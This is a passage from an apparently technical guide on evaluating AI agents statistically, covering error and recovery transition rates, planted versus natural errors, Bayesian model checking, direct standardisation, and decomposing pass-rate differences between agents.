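The control matters for judging scaffolds. After the error, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 39.7% of tasks with a plain prompt and 67.0% in the MobileRun scaffold. Lim and colleagues count this as better recovery, but MobileRun was 29 points ahead before the error and 27 points ahead after it, so its advantage on these tasks seems to come from general competence. On a smaller set of 65 errors located by people, its lead grew from 34 to 40 points, so it may also help recovery somewhat.

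The source of the errors can still bias a comparison. A Gemini Flash agent with the same plain prompt supplied 72 of the 312 errors, so the plain agent faced many situations where a very similar agent had already made a mistake. Drawing errors evenly from all the agents being compared, or reporting results separately by source, would reduce this problem.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) instead pushed each desktop agent off course partway through its own successful runs. The strongest open-weight agent, EvoCUA-32B, returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time on its own. Across agents, explicit instructions to return raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points. This comparison is informative because each agent faced the same errors with and without the instructions. Comparisons between agents are less reliable, because a stronger agent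 solves harder tasks and may therefore face harder tests. The test also counts only a return to the earlier state as a recovery, whereas ReInBench would count a different valid route too.

### Planted errors and agents' own errors

Planting errors lets evaluators control when an error happens and what it changes, but planted errors are often easier to notice than an agent's own. Dokme and colleagues point out that many recovery benchmarks make a tool fail or drop its confirmation message. An agent's own error, however, may look like success. For example, if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports that the change worked.

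Lim and colleagues found that training on planted errors may not carry over to real ones. They trained two reward models, which score possible actions, on data made by inserting errors into correct runs. Given two actions, these models picked the better one about 90% of the time on data similar to their training data, but only 49% and 52% of the time on 100 pairs from AndroidFlux, where guessing would give 50%. Agents not trained on planted errors also did worse on the AndroidFlux pairs, with accuracy falling from 71–74% to 58–60%. Some of the decline therefore comes from harder comparisons, but accuracy fell much more for the models trained on planted errors.

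Two agents given the same planted fault can have different chances to recover. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent's later tool calls may reveal that the planted information is false, reveal it too late, or never reveal it. Recording when the contradicting evidence first appeared would let an analyst distinguish an agent that ignored the evidence from one that never saw it. But looking for such evidence is part of recovery, so adjusting for when it appeared would hide an advantage of agents that check their work.

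A separate difficulty is that a weak agent may fail a task with or without the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) therefore compares the final state after a fault with that of the same model's run without one, and counts a recovery only if every recorded field matches. Two runs without a fault can also end differently, so the study compares such runs to show how often a mismatch occurs by chance. Comparing each model with itself removes much of the effect of general competence, but an agent that reaches the same wrong result with and without the fault counts as having recovered.

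### Causal readings of a recovery rate ratio

Suppose evaluators randomly assign runs to an old or a new scaffold. The difference in error rates at the first step is then an effect of the scaffold, because every run starts on track. The difference in recovery rates may not be an effect of the scaffold, because these rates are calculated only from the errors each scaffold failed to prevent. A scaffold that prevents mostly errors that are easy to recover from will have a lower recovery rate, even if it doesn't change how the agent handles any given error. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the number of unrecovered errors per run, which is calculated from all runs, including those without errors.

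*Causal invariance and identifiability for interventions in multi-state models* (Knudsen, Rytgaard and Martinussen, 2026) gives conditions for predicting the effect of changing one transition rate while leaving the others alone. The main condition is that nothing unmeasured affects both the changed transition and a competing or later one. For agents, the difficulty of an error can violate this condition if it isn't measured, because it may affect both whether a check catches the error and whether the agent recovers from it.

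For example, suppose a new check catches 60 of C's 80 easy errors, which gives C the same errors as D. Total errors fall by 60%. An analyst who assumes that C will still recover from 68% of its errors would expect unrecovered errors to fall from 32 to 12.8, but they fall only to 20, because the check mostly prevents errors that C would have fixed anyway. Lowering q in the pass-rate formula while keeping ρ fixed leads to the same mistake. Giving each type of error its own q and ρ corrects the prediction in this example, provided that the recorded types capture the differences in difficulty.

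Branching a run at a decision point gives more direct evidence about one way to help an agent recover. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using Qwen3-14B on household tasks in a text-based game. They replaced one observation with an outdated one, then continued the run both with and without a refresh, which retrieves the environment's current state. Across 106 tasks, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 16.0). When the original observation was correct, the refresh rescued two runs and harmed six.

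The rescues did not depend only on the new information. In a separate test with outdated observations, the refresh rescued ten tasks, and eight of those also succeeded when the scaffold made the same request but hid the answer from the model. Each branch ran once, with the model always choosing its most likely output, so the experiment cannot show how many rescues and harms would recur if outputs varied. Repeating each branch with varied outputs would show how much the refresh changes the probability of success from each state.

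## Checking the fitted model

A transition-rate regression returns estimates even when the data cannot support them or its assumptions are false. Some of these problems come from the study's design, so checking should start before anyone labels the logs.

### Simulating logs before the fit

The analyst chooses plausible transition rates, uses them to simulate logs with the planned numbers of models, scaffolds, tasks and runs, and fits the regression to the simulated logs. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and testing statistical models, describes this kind of simulation as arguably the only point at which an analyst can compare estimates of unobserved quantities with their true values.

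The simulated logs for agents A and B from the first section cover 50 runs each. On average, each agent spends 200 steps in error, from which A recovers 10 times and B 40 times. B's true recovery rate is 4 times A's, and a typical 95% interval for the ratio runs from 2 to 8, which is enough to tell the agents apart. If B made errors as often as A and recovered only 1.5 times as fast, the interval would run from about 0.65 to 3.4. That interval includes 1, so evaluators who care about differences of that size need more runs.

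The intervals from a single simulation can miss the true rates by chance, so the analyst repeats the simulation many times and counts how often the 95% intervals contain the true rates. A share well below 95% means the model is overconfident, as complete pooling was in the simulations by Halverson and colleagues. Simulation-based calibration also draws new true rates from the priors each time, which tests the software over the whole range the priors allow.

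Very wide priors can make these simulated datasets absurd. *Bayesian Workflow* mentions a model of air pollution whose priors produced air denser than a black hole. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends checking that some datasets simulated from the priors are extreme but believable and that none are completely implausible. If many simulated agents recover from every error within one step, the priors need tightening.

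The simulated logs should also have the flaws the analyst expects in the real ones, such as step limits, crashes and labelling mistakes. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 1% of A's on-track steps as errors that last one step. In 50 runs, this adds about eight false errors and eight false recoveries, which raises the estimate of q from 0.025 to 0.035 and that of r from 0.05 to 0.087. More runs would not remove this bias. Correcting it requires better labelling or a model that includes labelling mistakes.

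If the regression can't estimate the true rates accurately even from clean simulated logs, *Bayesian Workflow* advises simplifying it until it can. In an agent regression, this means removing interactions first and then random effects, and adding them back one at a time to find which one causes the problem.

### Sampler convergence

Software for hierarchical models usually runs several chains, each of which samples parameter values from a different starting point. The statistic R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. According to *Bayesian Workflow*, the standard is a value below 1.01 for every quantity of interest. In the study of problem-solving logs by Kim and colleagues, the highest values were 1.03 and 1.06 for the two tasks, after four chains of 300,000 iterations each. Some of their parameters therefore missed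 this standard, though the effects they discuss may have converged better than the worst parameter.

Other warning signs are a low effective sample size, which means that the draws contain little independent information, and divergent transitions, which mean that the sampler could not follow the shape of the posterior. Divergences are common in hierarchical models when the spread of a group of effects may be close to zero. As the spread between scaffolds shrinks, for example, their effects must all move closer to zero, so the region the sampler must explore narrows like a funnel. Writing each effect as the spread multiplied by a standardised effect often solves the problem. With only three scaffolds, a tighter prior on the spread or ordinary, non-hierarchical coefficients may work better.

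Poor convergence often points to a fault in the model, so running the sampler for longer should not be the first response. *Bayesian Workflow* describes a logistic regression with 35,000 data points and nine sets of random effects that was still running after several hours. The advice was to start with no random effects, add one set at a time, and use only 200 iterations while looking for the fault.

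### Predicted and observed counts

Convergence shows only that the software has fitted the model it was given. To check whether that model fits the data well, the analyst draws rates from the posterior, uses them to simulate the whole evaluation, and repeats this many times. According to *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), any feature of the real data that would be very unlikely in these simulations is a sign of misfit. For agents, the analyst compares the real and simulated values in each cell for the numbers of errors, recoveries and passes, and for the time spent in error.

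The simulation should follow each run step by step rather than draw counts directly from the fitted Poisson regression, because the regression used the Poisson distribution only to estimate the rates. If a cell has 20 errors and the model expects 16 recoveries, Poisson draws will give more recoveries than errors about 13% of the time. The draws also vary more than real recoveries can, so a check based on them would miss some misfits.

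In the following constructed example, a regression with no benchmark effects predicts a recovery probability of 0.20 per step everywhere.

| Benchmark | Steps in error | Predicted recoveries | Approximate 95% range | Observed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 400 | 80 | 64–96 | 90 |
| Coding 2 | 300 | 60 | 46–74 | 64 |
| Coding 3 | 200 | 40 | 29–51 | 38 |
| Web | 100 | 20 | 12–28 | 8 |
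| All | 1,000 | 200 | 175–225 | 200 |

The model predicts the total exactly, but its prediction for the web benchmark is 2.5 times too high. If the model were correct, eight or fewer recoveries on that benchmark would occur in fewer than one in a thousand evaluations. The error also affects predicted pass rates. If s, q and b are all 0.05, a recovery probability of 0.20 implies an eventual pass rate of 83%, while the observed value of 0.08 implies 72%.

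The matching total is not evidence for the model, because a Poisson regression with an intercept always reproduces the total number of events in its own data. If each benchmark had an unpooled coefficient, every row would match for the same reason. The most informative comparisons therefore use features that the regression did not fit directly, such as the pass rate or the longest error.

| Mismatch | Possible cause | Change to try |
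|---|---|---|
| Wrong number of recoveries on one benchmark | Missing benchmark effect or interaction | Add it with partial pooling |
| Too few very long errors in the simulations | Falling recovery rate, or frailty | Add bands for the age of the error, or task effects |
| Too little variation between tasks in the simulations | Missing task effects | Add task effects to both rates |
| Too few passes, although errors and recoveries match | Agents succeed with an error still present | Add a direct move from error to success |
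| Too many passes, although the rates match | The simulation ignores the step limit | Apply each run's own limit |

With 210 cells, about ten will fall outside their 95% ranges by chance even if the model is correct. A group of such cells that share a scaffold or benchmark is more worrying than the same number scattered at random.

Repeated runs of the same task provide another check. If an agent passes 80% of runs and every task is equally hard, two attempts at the same task should both pass 64% of the time. If the agent instead always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 60% of the time, both attempts should pass 68% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends this gap as a simple test for hidden differences between runs, and a regression with adequate task effects should reproduce it.

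### Effects that change with time in error

The analyst checks proportionality by adding an interaction between the scaffold and the age of the error. In this constructed example, scaffold 2 runs tests automatically.

| Steps already spent in error | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 80 recoveries in 400 steps (0.20) | 120 recoveries in 300 steps (0.40) | 2.0 |
| 2 or more | 60 recoveries in 600 steps (0.10) | 40 recoveries in 400 steps (0.10) | 1.0 |

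A regression with age bands but no interaction gives a single ratio of about 1.6, which is wrong for both new and old errors. The ratio for old errors is half the ratio for new ones, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.82, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst should keep the interaction and report both ratios. With half as much data, the interval would reach 1, so a study with few recoveries can easily miss a change of this size.

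Frailty can also make the ratio change, so a changing ratio doesn't prove that the tests stop helping after two steps. Adding error type and task effects to the model shows how much of the change remains among similar errors. The same check applies to the error rate, using time since the run started or last recovered instead of the age of the error.

### Sensitivity to the priors on the spreads

The analyst next refits the model with narrower and wider priors on the spreads and compares the conclusions that people will act on. Two cells from the section on pooling show why the choice of prior matters for some cells and not others. The table gives the probability that each cell's recovery rate is below 0.10 per step, for three values of the standard deviation of rates across cells, with the average rate held at 0.20.

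| Standard deviation across cells | No recoveries in 6 steps | 60 recoveries in 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01% | below 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 0.2% |

The conclusion about the second cell is safe, but the first cell could look almost certainly acceptable or probably unacceptable, depending on a spread that the data may barely determine. When a conclusion changes between defensible priors, the analyst should report the range of answers or collect more recoveries in that cell, rather than pick the prior that gives the most convenient answer. Refitting with a different prior would also help show whether the near-identical country effects in Kim and colleagues' study came from the data or the prior.

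### Leaving out whole tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks

The checks so far compare the model with the data used to fit it. A stricter test is to predict data held out of the fit. Rows held out at random are still related to the rows used for fitting, because rows from the same run share an agent, a task and often the same error, and runs of the same task share its difficulty. A model can therefore predict the held-out rows well by using task difficulties estimated from the other rows.

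A model's score can depend much more on whether it is checked on new configurations or new tests than one might expect. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) ran 105 configurations of a microscope-controlling agent on 53 tests, 1,949 runs in total, and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether a run would pass. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.78 when they left out whole configurations but kept the tests shared, and 0.55 when they left out whole tests. The second version also lacked the test's identity, which had been the strongest predictor in the first.

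The same problem affects predictions of failure from partial runs. *GRADE* (2026), which predicts outcomes from the structure of agents' runs, repeated its analysis with all runs of a task on the same side of the train-test split. The improvement in prediction on the τ-bench data shrank to roughly 60% of its earlier size, and the improvement on SWE-agent runs was no longer established. Only 5 of the 35 SWE-agent tasks had any successful run, which was too few for a confidence interval based on resampling tasks.

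The data to leave out depend on the claim being tested. To test predictions for new tasks, the analyst leaves out every agent's runs of the chosen tasks. To test predictions for new scaffolds or benchmarks, the analyst leaves out one scaffold or one benchmark at a time. The model has no estimated effect for a scaffold that was left out, so it predicts from the average and spread of scaffold effects, and its intervals should be wide. If the observed counts often fall outside these intervals, the model understates the uncertainty about new scaffolds. A study with three scaffolds allows only three such tests, so passing all of them is weak evidence that the model's predictions for new scaffolds are reliable.

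Even when whole tasks are held out for testing, a high score may reflect only differences in difficulty between tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within each task, because it gives every run of a task the same score.

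In the larger collections studied, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between different combinations of model and task. Monitors that watched the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, while stopping runs early became worthwhile at about 0.84 to 0.93. A recovery regression meant for live monitoring therefore needs testing on repeated runs of the same task by the same agent, as well as on new tasks.

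### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain in April 2026, and this software has the most complete published set of checks for a Markov model of agent runs. It turns each step of a run into a list of features, such as the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry. Ward clustering then repeatedly merges the most similar groups of steps. The software sets the number of groups by how well separated they are, and these groups become the states of the Markov model.

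Next it counts the transitions between states and adds one to every count, so that no transition has an estimated probability of zero. With m intermediate states and two final ones, the probability of moving from state i to state j is

(c(i→j) + 1) / (c(i) + m + 2),

where c(i→j) is the number of such moves and c(i) is the number of moves out of state i. This smoothing can be strong when data are scarce. With five intermediate states, a state that the agents left ten times without ever failing gets a failure probability of 1/17, or about 6%. For intervals, the software uses both a Dirichlet posterior and a bootstrap, which refits the model to resampled runs.

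TraceToChain accepts the fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The first test uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, to compare the chain with a second-order version. In a second-order chain, the next state depends on the previous two. The second test compares predicted and observed first-passage times, which here are the numbers of steps that successful runs took to finish. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

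The KS and AIC tests are both needed because a model can predict when agents finish and still be wrong about the steps they take. On 30 simulated datasets from a first-order chain, the software accepted every fit. On 15 datasets from a second-order chain, the KS test rejected none of the fits and the AIC test rejected all of them.

For the held-out test, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 400 runs for each of seven frameworks, using chains modelled on a published classification of agent failures. The software fitted a new chain to 200 of each framework's runs and predicted the share of the other 200 that would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The largest error for any framework was 0.053, and the median across frameworks was 0.048. A share estimated from 200 runs has a standard error of up to 0.035, so random variation in the test runs could account for much of the error.

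The frameworks are named after real agent designs, such as ReAct and Reflexion, but known Markov chains generated all the runs. The result shows that the software can recover a chain when one exists, which is the same kind of evidence as simulating logs before a fit. The paper leaves raw trajectories from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work, because using them first requires stable definitions of each step's features.

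TraceToChain has no covariates, so its checks need changes before they can test a regression:

- **Clustering** does not carry over, because the error state needs labels.
- **Smoothing** gives way to partial pooling.
- **The order test** becomes a test of whether history improves predictions. The analyst adds the number of earlier recoveries or the time since the error began, and compares the models on left-out tasks. This should come after adding the covariates, because pooling agents with different rates can make a first-order process look second-order.
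- **The first-passage test** carries over if the analyst simulates each run with its own covariates and step limit. Applying it to recovery times as well as finishing times makes it more useful for the four-state model.
- **The held-out split and the bootstrap** should keep all runs of a task together. Splitting by run was safe in the simulations because all of a framework's runs came from one chain.

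*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on order from real logs. It measures how uncertain an agent's next activity is, in bits, given its most recent ones. For SWE-agent, the uncertainty was 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the last activity, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. So the second-to-last activity still helps predict the next one, but the one before it adds almost nothing. On web tasks from Mind2Web, the estimate rose from 0.74 bits given the last activity to 0.79 given the last two. True uncertainty can't rise with more information, so differences of this size may be estimation error.

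These activities are actions such as searching and editing, so the figures do not show whether error and recovery rates depend on history. Extra history also did not help Cho and colleagues predict failure, since the average AUROC was 0.021 lower with measures based on the last two activities than with measures based on one. An analyst should therefore keep a history covariate only if it improves predictions of the transitions under study.

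## Comparing agents by transition rates and by pass rates

A regression that passes these checks estimates each agent's error rate and recovery rate on each kind of task. To compare two agents, an analyst has to combine these rates over the same set of tasks for both.

### A common mix of tasks

Suppose agent E ran mostly coding tasks and agent F mostly web tasks, with these constructed totals for the error state.

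| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 90 recoveries in 300 steps (0.30) | 35 recoveries in 100 steps (0.35) |
| Web tasks | 10 recoveries in 100 steps (0.10) | 36 recoveries in 300 steps (0.12) |
| All tasks | 100 recoveries in 400 steps (0.25) | 71 recoveries in 400 steps (0.18) |

F recovers faster on both kinds of task, but E has the higher overall recovery rate because most of its errors came on tasks where recovery is easier. The overall rates measure how each agent did on the tasks it was given, so they don't show which agent would recover faster on the same tasks.

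For that, the analyst chooses a reference mix of tasks and averages each agent's rates over it. With half coding and half web tasks, E's rate is 0.20 and F's is 0.235. Demographers call this direct standardisation. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace it to 1844, when an actuary named Neison used it to compare mortality in districts with different age structures. (The averages are not forecasts of total recoveries divided by total steps in error, which also depend on how many errors each agent makes on each kind of task.)

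Indirect standardisation keeps each agent's own mix of tasks and divides the agent's recoveries by the number a standard agent would have made in the same exposure. Only the standard agent needs a rate for every category, which helps when recoveries are sparse, but the resulting ratios are not comparable between agents. Suppose the standard agent recovers at a rate of 0.30 per step in error on coding tasks and 0.10 on web tasks, and two other agents both recover at 0.30 and 0.20. One spends 300 steps in error on coding tasks and 100 on web tasks, so it has 110 recoveries against an expected 100, a ratio of 1.1. The other spends 100 and 300, so it has 90 against an expected 60, a ratio of 1.5, even though both agents recover at the same rates on each type of task. As Keiding and Clayton recount, the statistician Yule raised this problem in 1934 and judged the indirect approach "hardly a method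 of standardisation at all".

The reference mix should resemble the work that users will give the agent, and its categories must be narrow enough that the agents' tasks within each one are similar. Keiding and Clayton describe an 1882 study of 341 deaths among Danish doctors. Medicine looked like an unhealthy profession when the expected number of deaths was calculated from national death rates by age, which gave 301. It looked healthy when separate rates were used for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts, because the expected number rose to 392. A category such as "coding" could mislead in the same way if one agent's coding tasks were small repairs and the other's were whole programs.

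A hierarchical regression can predict rates for every task in the mix, even those an agent never attempted, though predictions for unattempted tasks rest on the pooling assumptions rather than the agent's own data. The analyst should predict each task's rate and then average the predictions. Setting the task effect to zero instead gives the rate on a typical task, which is lower than the average rate. If log rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 1, the average is 1.65 times the typical rate.

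As with types of error, the choice of mix can change which agent ranks first, so a comparison should report the rates for each category alongside the standardised ones.

### The probability that one agent is better

For each posterior draw, the analyst standardises both agents' rates and takes their ratio. If recoveries are independent and the prior is nearly flat, the recovery rate ratio for F against E is about 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.65. The probability of superiority is the share of draws in which the ratio exceeds 1, about 82% here. Some statisticians use the same name for a different quantity, the chance that a random result from one group beats a random result from another.

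The probability of superiority can be high even when the difference is small. With enough data, it would approach 100% even for a true ratio of 1.01. Analysts can avoid this problem by choosing a margin before seeing the results and estimating the probability that the ratio is at least that large. The probability that F recovers at least 1.25 times as fast as E is only about 36%.

The probability that an agent is better on both rates is the share of draws in which it has the lower error rate and the higher recovery rate. Multiplying the two separate probabilities is wrong if the estimates are correlated. If F had a 90% probability of a lower error rate and an 82% probability of a higher recovery rate, the joint probability could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

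### From rates back to pass rates

The same draws give pass rates. For each draw, the analyst puts each task's s, q, r and b into the formula for the eventual pass rate and averages the results over the mix. The spread of these averages across draws gives the interval.

Averaging the rates across tasks before applying the formula gives a different pass rate from applying the formula to each task and averaging the results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a rate of 0.05 per on-track step on every task. It makes errors it will never undo at a rate of 0.0025 per on-track step on half the tasks and 0.10 on the other half. It passes 95.2% of the first half and 33.3% of the second, or 64.3% overall. Putting the average rate of unrecovered errors into the formula gives 49.4%.

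With a step limit, the analyst instead multiplies the transition matrices for each step up to the limit and reads the probability of success by then from the product. Gorfine and colleagues describe the continuous-time version, which gives the probability of being in each state at any time. If recovery depends on how long ago the error occurred, simulating runs is usually easier.

### Splitting a difference in pass rates

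Agent A from the first section has an error probability of 0.025 per on-track step, recovers from half its errors and passes 80% of the time. Suppose agent G errs twice as often (q = 0.05) but recovers from 90% of its errors, with s and b both still 0.05. G passes 90.9% of the time. To find how much of the 10.9-point gap comes from each rate, the analyst starts with A's rates and substitutes G's one at a time.

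| Order of substitution | Effect of G's error rate | Effect of G's recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate first | −13.3 (80.0% to 66.7%) | +24.2 (66.7% to 90.9%) | +10.9 |
| Recovery first | −4.3 (95.2% to 90.9%) | +15.2 (80.0% to 95.2%) | +10.9 |
| Average | −8.8 | +19.7 | +10.9 |

The two orders give different results because extra errors lower the pass rate less when the agent recovers from most of them. Starting from A, changing only the error rate lowers the pass rate by 13.3 points, and changing only the recovery rate raises it by 15.2. Changing both adds a joint effect of 9.0 points to the sum of these two changes. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method popular in economics, assigns the joint effect entirely to one factor or the other. Averaging over both orders divides it equally between them.

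The averaging has origins in both demography and game theory. In demography, Kitagawa proposed it in 1955 to split a difference in death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to the rates at each age. Das Gupta (1993) extended it to any function of any number of factors in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's winnings by averaging what each player adds over every order in which players could join. Shorrocks (2013) built a general decomposition method on this idea in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*.

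If two agents also differ in s and b, there are four factors and 24 possible orders in which to change them, but only 16 combinations of rates to evaluate. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights and shows how to move several factors together. An analyst could, for example, treat r and b as one factor that covers everything that happens after an error.

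Percentages are a poor way to present the parts of a difference when those parts have opposite signs. Recovery accounts for 181% of G's advantage over A, and errors for −81%. The same problem arises in *Explaining the Decline of Child Mortality in 44 Developing Countries* (2020) for Côte d'Ivoire, where one part of the change raised mortality by 4 deaths per thousand births and the other lowered it by 34. Das Gupta advises ignoring the percentage for a negative effect and interpreting the effect itself.

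Using odds of failure instead of pass rates removes the need to average effects over both orders. In the constant-rate model, the odds of failure are q(1−ρ)/s, so the effects of errors and recovery multiply, and their order doesn't matter. G's error rate doubles A's odds of failure and its recovery share divides them by five, which takes them from 0.25 to 0.10. However, few readers think in odds, and the result holds only without a step limit. With a limit of 20 steps, A passes 55.2% of the time and G 58.6%. Averaging the effects on the pass rate over both orders still works, and gives −4.9 percentage points for errors and +8.3 for recovery.

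The split also depends on which probabilities the analyst varies, because one entry in each row of the transition matrix must offset any change in the others. Riffe, Villavicencio and González-Forero (2024), in *Sensitivity and decomposition of multistate healthy life expectancy*, examined this in a model where people become disabled, recover and die. In their US data, women aged 50 could expect about 1.5 more years without disability than men. When the probability of death offset the changes, differences in the onset of disability contributed −0.57 years to the gap. When the probability of staying in the same state offset them, the contribution was +0.01 years. Riffe and colleagues recommend the second choice, because with the first, a higher risk of disability means a lower risk of death and so appears to lengthen healthy life.

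The equivalent mistake for agents is to hold the probability of staying in error fixed. Raising A's recovery probability from 0.05 to 0.10 would then reduce its failure probability to zero, and A would appear to pass every task. With the failure probability held fixed instead, as earlier, the same increase gives a pass rate of 85.7%.

Demographers have used this kind of analysis to separate the onset of disability from recovery. Moretti, Riffe and Lorenti (2026), in *Multistate analysis and decomposition of disability-free life expectancy trends at mid-to-older ages*, found that more frequent recovery contributed most to the changes in disability-free life expectancy in Italy between 2004 and 2019.

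The counts published by Duan and colleagues allow a simpler version for agents. On the desktop tasks, Kimi K2.5 left 3.6 fewer unrecovered errors per 100 runs than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged over both orders, Kimi left 8.1 fewer because it made fewer errors and 4.5 more because it recovered from a smaller share of them. If errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 4.5 is roughly −2 to 11, so these data do not establish that Kimi is worse at recovering.

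An averaged split describes an existing difference and is not a forecast. If A's developer could copy G's recovery without changing A's error rate, the relevant figure would be the single step from 80.0% to 95.2%. Even that figure assumes recovery can change without affecting the other rates. Das Gupta warns that the effects in a decomposition need not be causal.

### Ranking on rates or on pass rates

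The main argument for comparing agents on transition rates is that they show what to fix. To halve G's unrecovered errors through better recovery, a developer would have to raise its recovery probability from 0.45 to 0.95 per step, at which point almost no error would last beyond one step. Halving G's error rate to 0.025, which A already achieves, would have the same effect on the pass rate. A's unrecovered errors could be halved by raising its recovery probability from 0.05 to only 0.15. Transition rates also distinguish agents such as A and B, which pass equally often.

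One objection to comparing agents by transition rates is that the rates depend on how the analyst defines an error. Pass rates also depend on definitions, since someone has to write the grader and set the step limit, but users can judge whether a grader is reasonable more easily than whether a definition of an error is. The number of unrecovered errors depends less on the definition than either transition rate does. In the earlier example of two label rules, the narrower definition cut the recovery share from 83% to 50%, but both definitions left 15 errors unrecovered. The objection holds against comparing q or ρ between studies with different rules, but it is much weaker when the same rules apply to all the agents.

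Labels also cost money. In the study by Duan and colleagues, the three researchers checked every label and reread the whole run together whenever the two labelling models disagreed. Evaluators can reduce the cost by labelling a random sample of successful runs and another of failed runs, then weighting the samples to match the true proportions of successes and failures. The expense is easiest to justify when pass rates are close, as with A and B, where about 50 labelled runs of each agent are enough to tell their recovery rates apart. Labelling may not be worth it when the pass rates are very different and nobody plans to improve either agent.

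A third difficulty is that two rates may not show which agent is better overall, as with Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An analyst can call one agent better overall only when it is better on both rates, and report the probability that it is. Combining the two rates into one score requires weights, and the natural score, q(1−ρ)/s, is the odds of failure. A single ranking built from transition rates therefore tends to reproduce the ranking by pass rate.

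Users want finished tasks, so the pass rate is largely sufficient for choosing an agent. It should be measured on the user's own mix of tasks and under the user's own step limit, and it does not require assuming that transition rates are constant. Ranking the underlying models rather than complete agents also requires testing them in several scaffolds. Transition rates become useful when conditions change. For example, if a person starts supervising the agent, the old pass rate cannot show how many runs that person will have to interrupt.

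Pass rates are better for ranking agents, but transition rates are better for explaining the ranking, choosing between agents with similar pass rates, and deciding what to improve.

### The cost of an error

Neither kind of rate measures how much harm an error does. A click on the wrong field and a duplicate payment each count as one error, and undoing either counts as one recovery.

How much harm an agent does depends on when its errors cause damage. B makes 2.5 times as many errors per run as A, but its errors end sooner, and both agents spend an average of four steps per run in error. If an error does damage for as long as it lasts, as when a website is down, the two agents do equal harm. If the damage happens at once, as when an agent sends a private file to the wrong person, B does 2.5 times as much. If only unrecovered errors matter, the agents are equal, with 0.2 per run each.

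The cost of errors can also reverse a ranking by pass rate. G passes more often than A but makes 0.91 errors per run, compared with 0.40 for A. If every error has an immediate cost, A is the better choice once the cost per error exceeds about 21% of the value of a finished task.

A report can give errors per run for each level of severity and let readers decide how much weight each level gets. The most serious errors may be too rare to appear in the runs. If an agent makes none in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such errors is still about one run in 100, which could be unacceptable for an agent that handles payments.

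### What to report

If a report gives the counts behind its rates, readers can recalculate the results for their own mix of tasks. A report that compares agents should include at least the following.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| State definitions | Rules for when an error begins and ends, and how the analysis treats crashes, step limits and successes with an error still present |
| Labels | How the evaluators chose runs for labelling, who or what labelled them, and how often the labellers agreed |
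| Clock | The unit of exposure, such as steps or tool calls, and what one unit contains in each scaffold |
| Exposure and events | Time spent in each state and the number of each transition, for every cell, including cells with zero recoveries |
| Reference mix | The weight of each task category, the reason for choosing it, and any category that an agent never attempted or in which it made no errors |
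| Error and recovery rates | Standardised rates for each agent, rate ratios with 95% intervals, and the probability that one agent is better on each rate and on both |
| Pass rate | The observed value and the one predicted from the rates, on the same mix and with the same step limit, each with an interval |
| Severity | Errors per run at each level of harm, with upper limits for kinds of error that did not occur |
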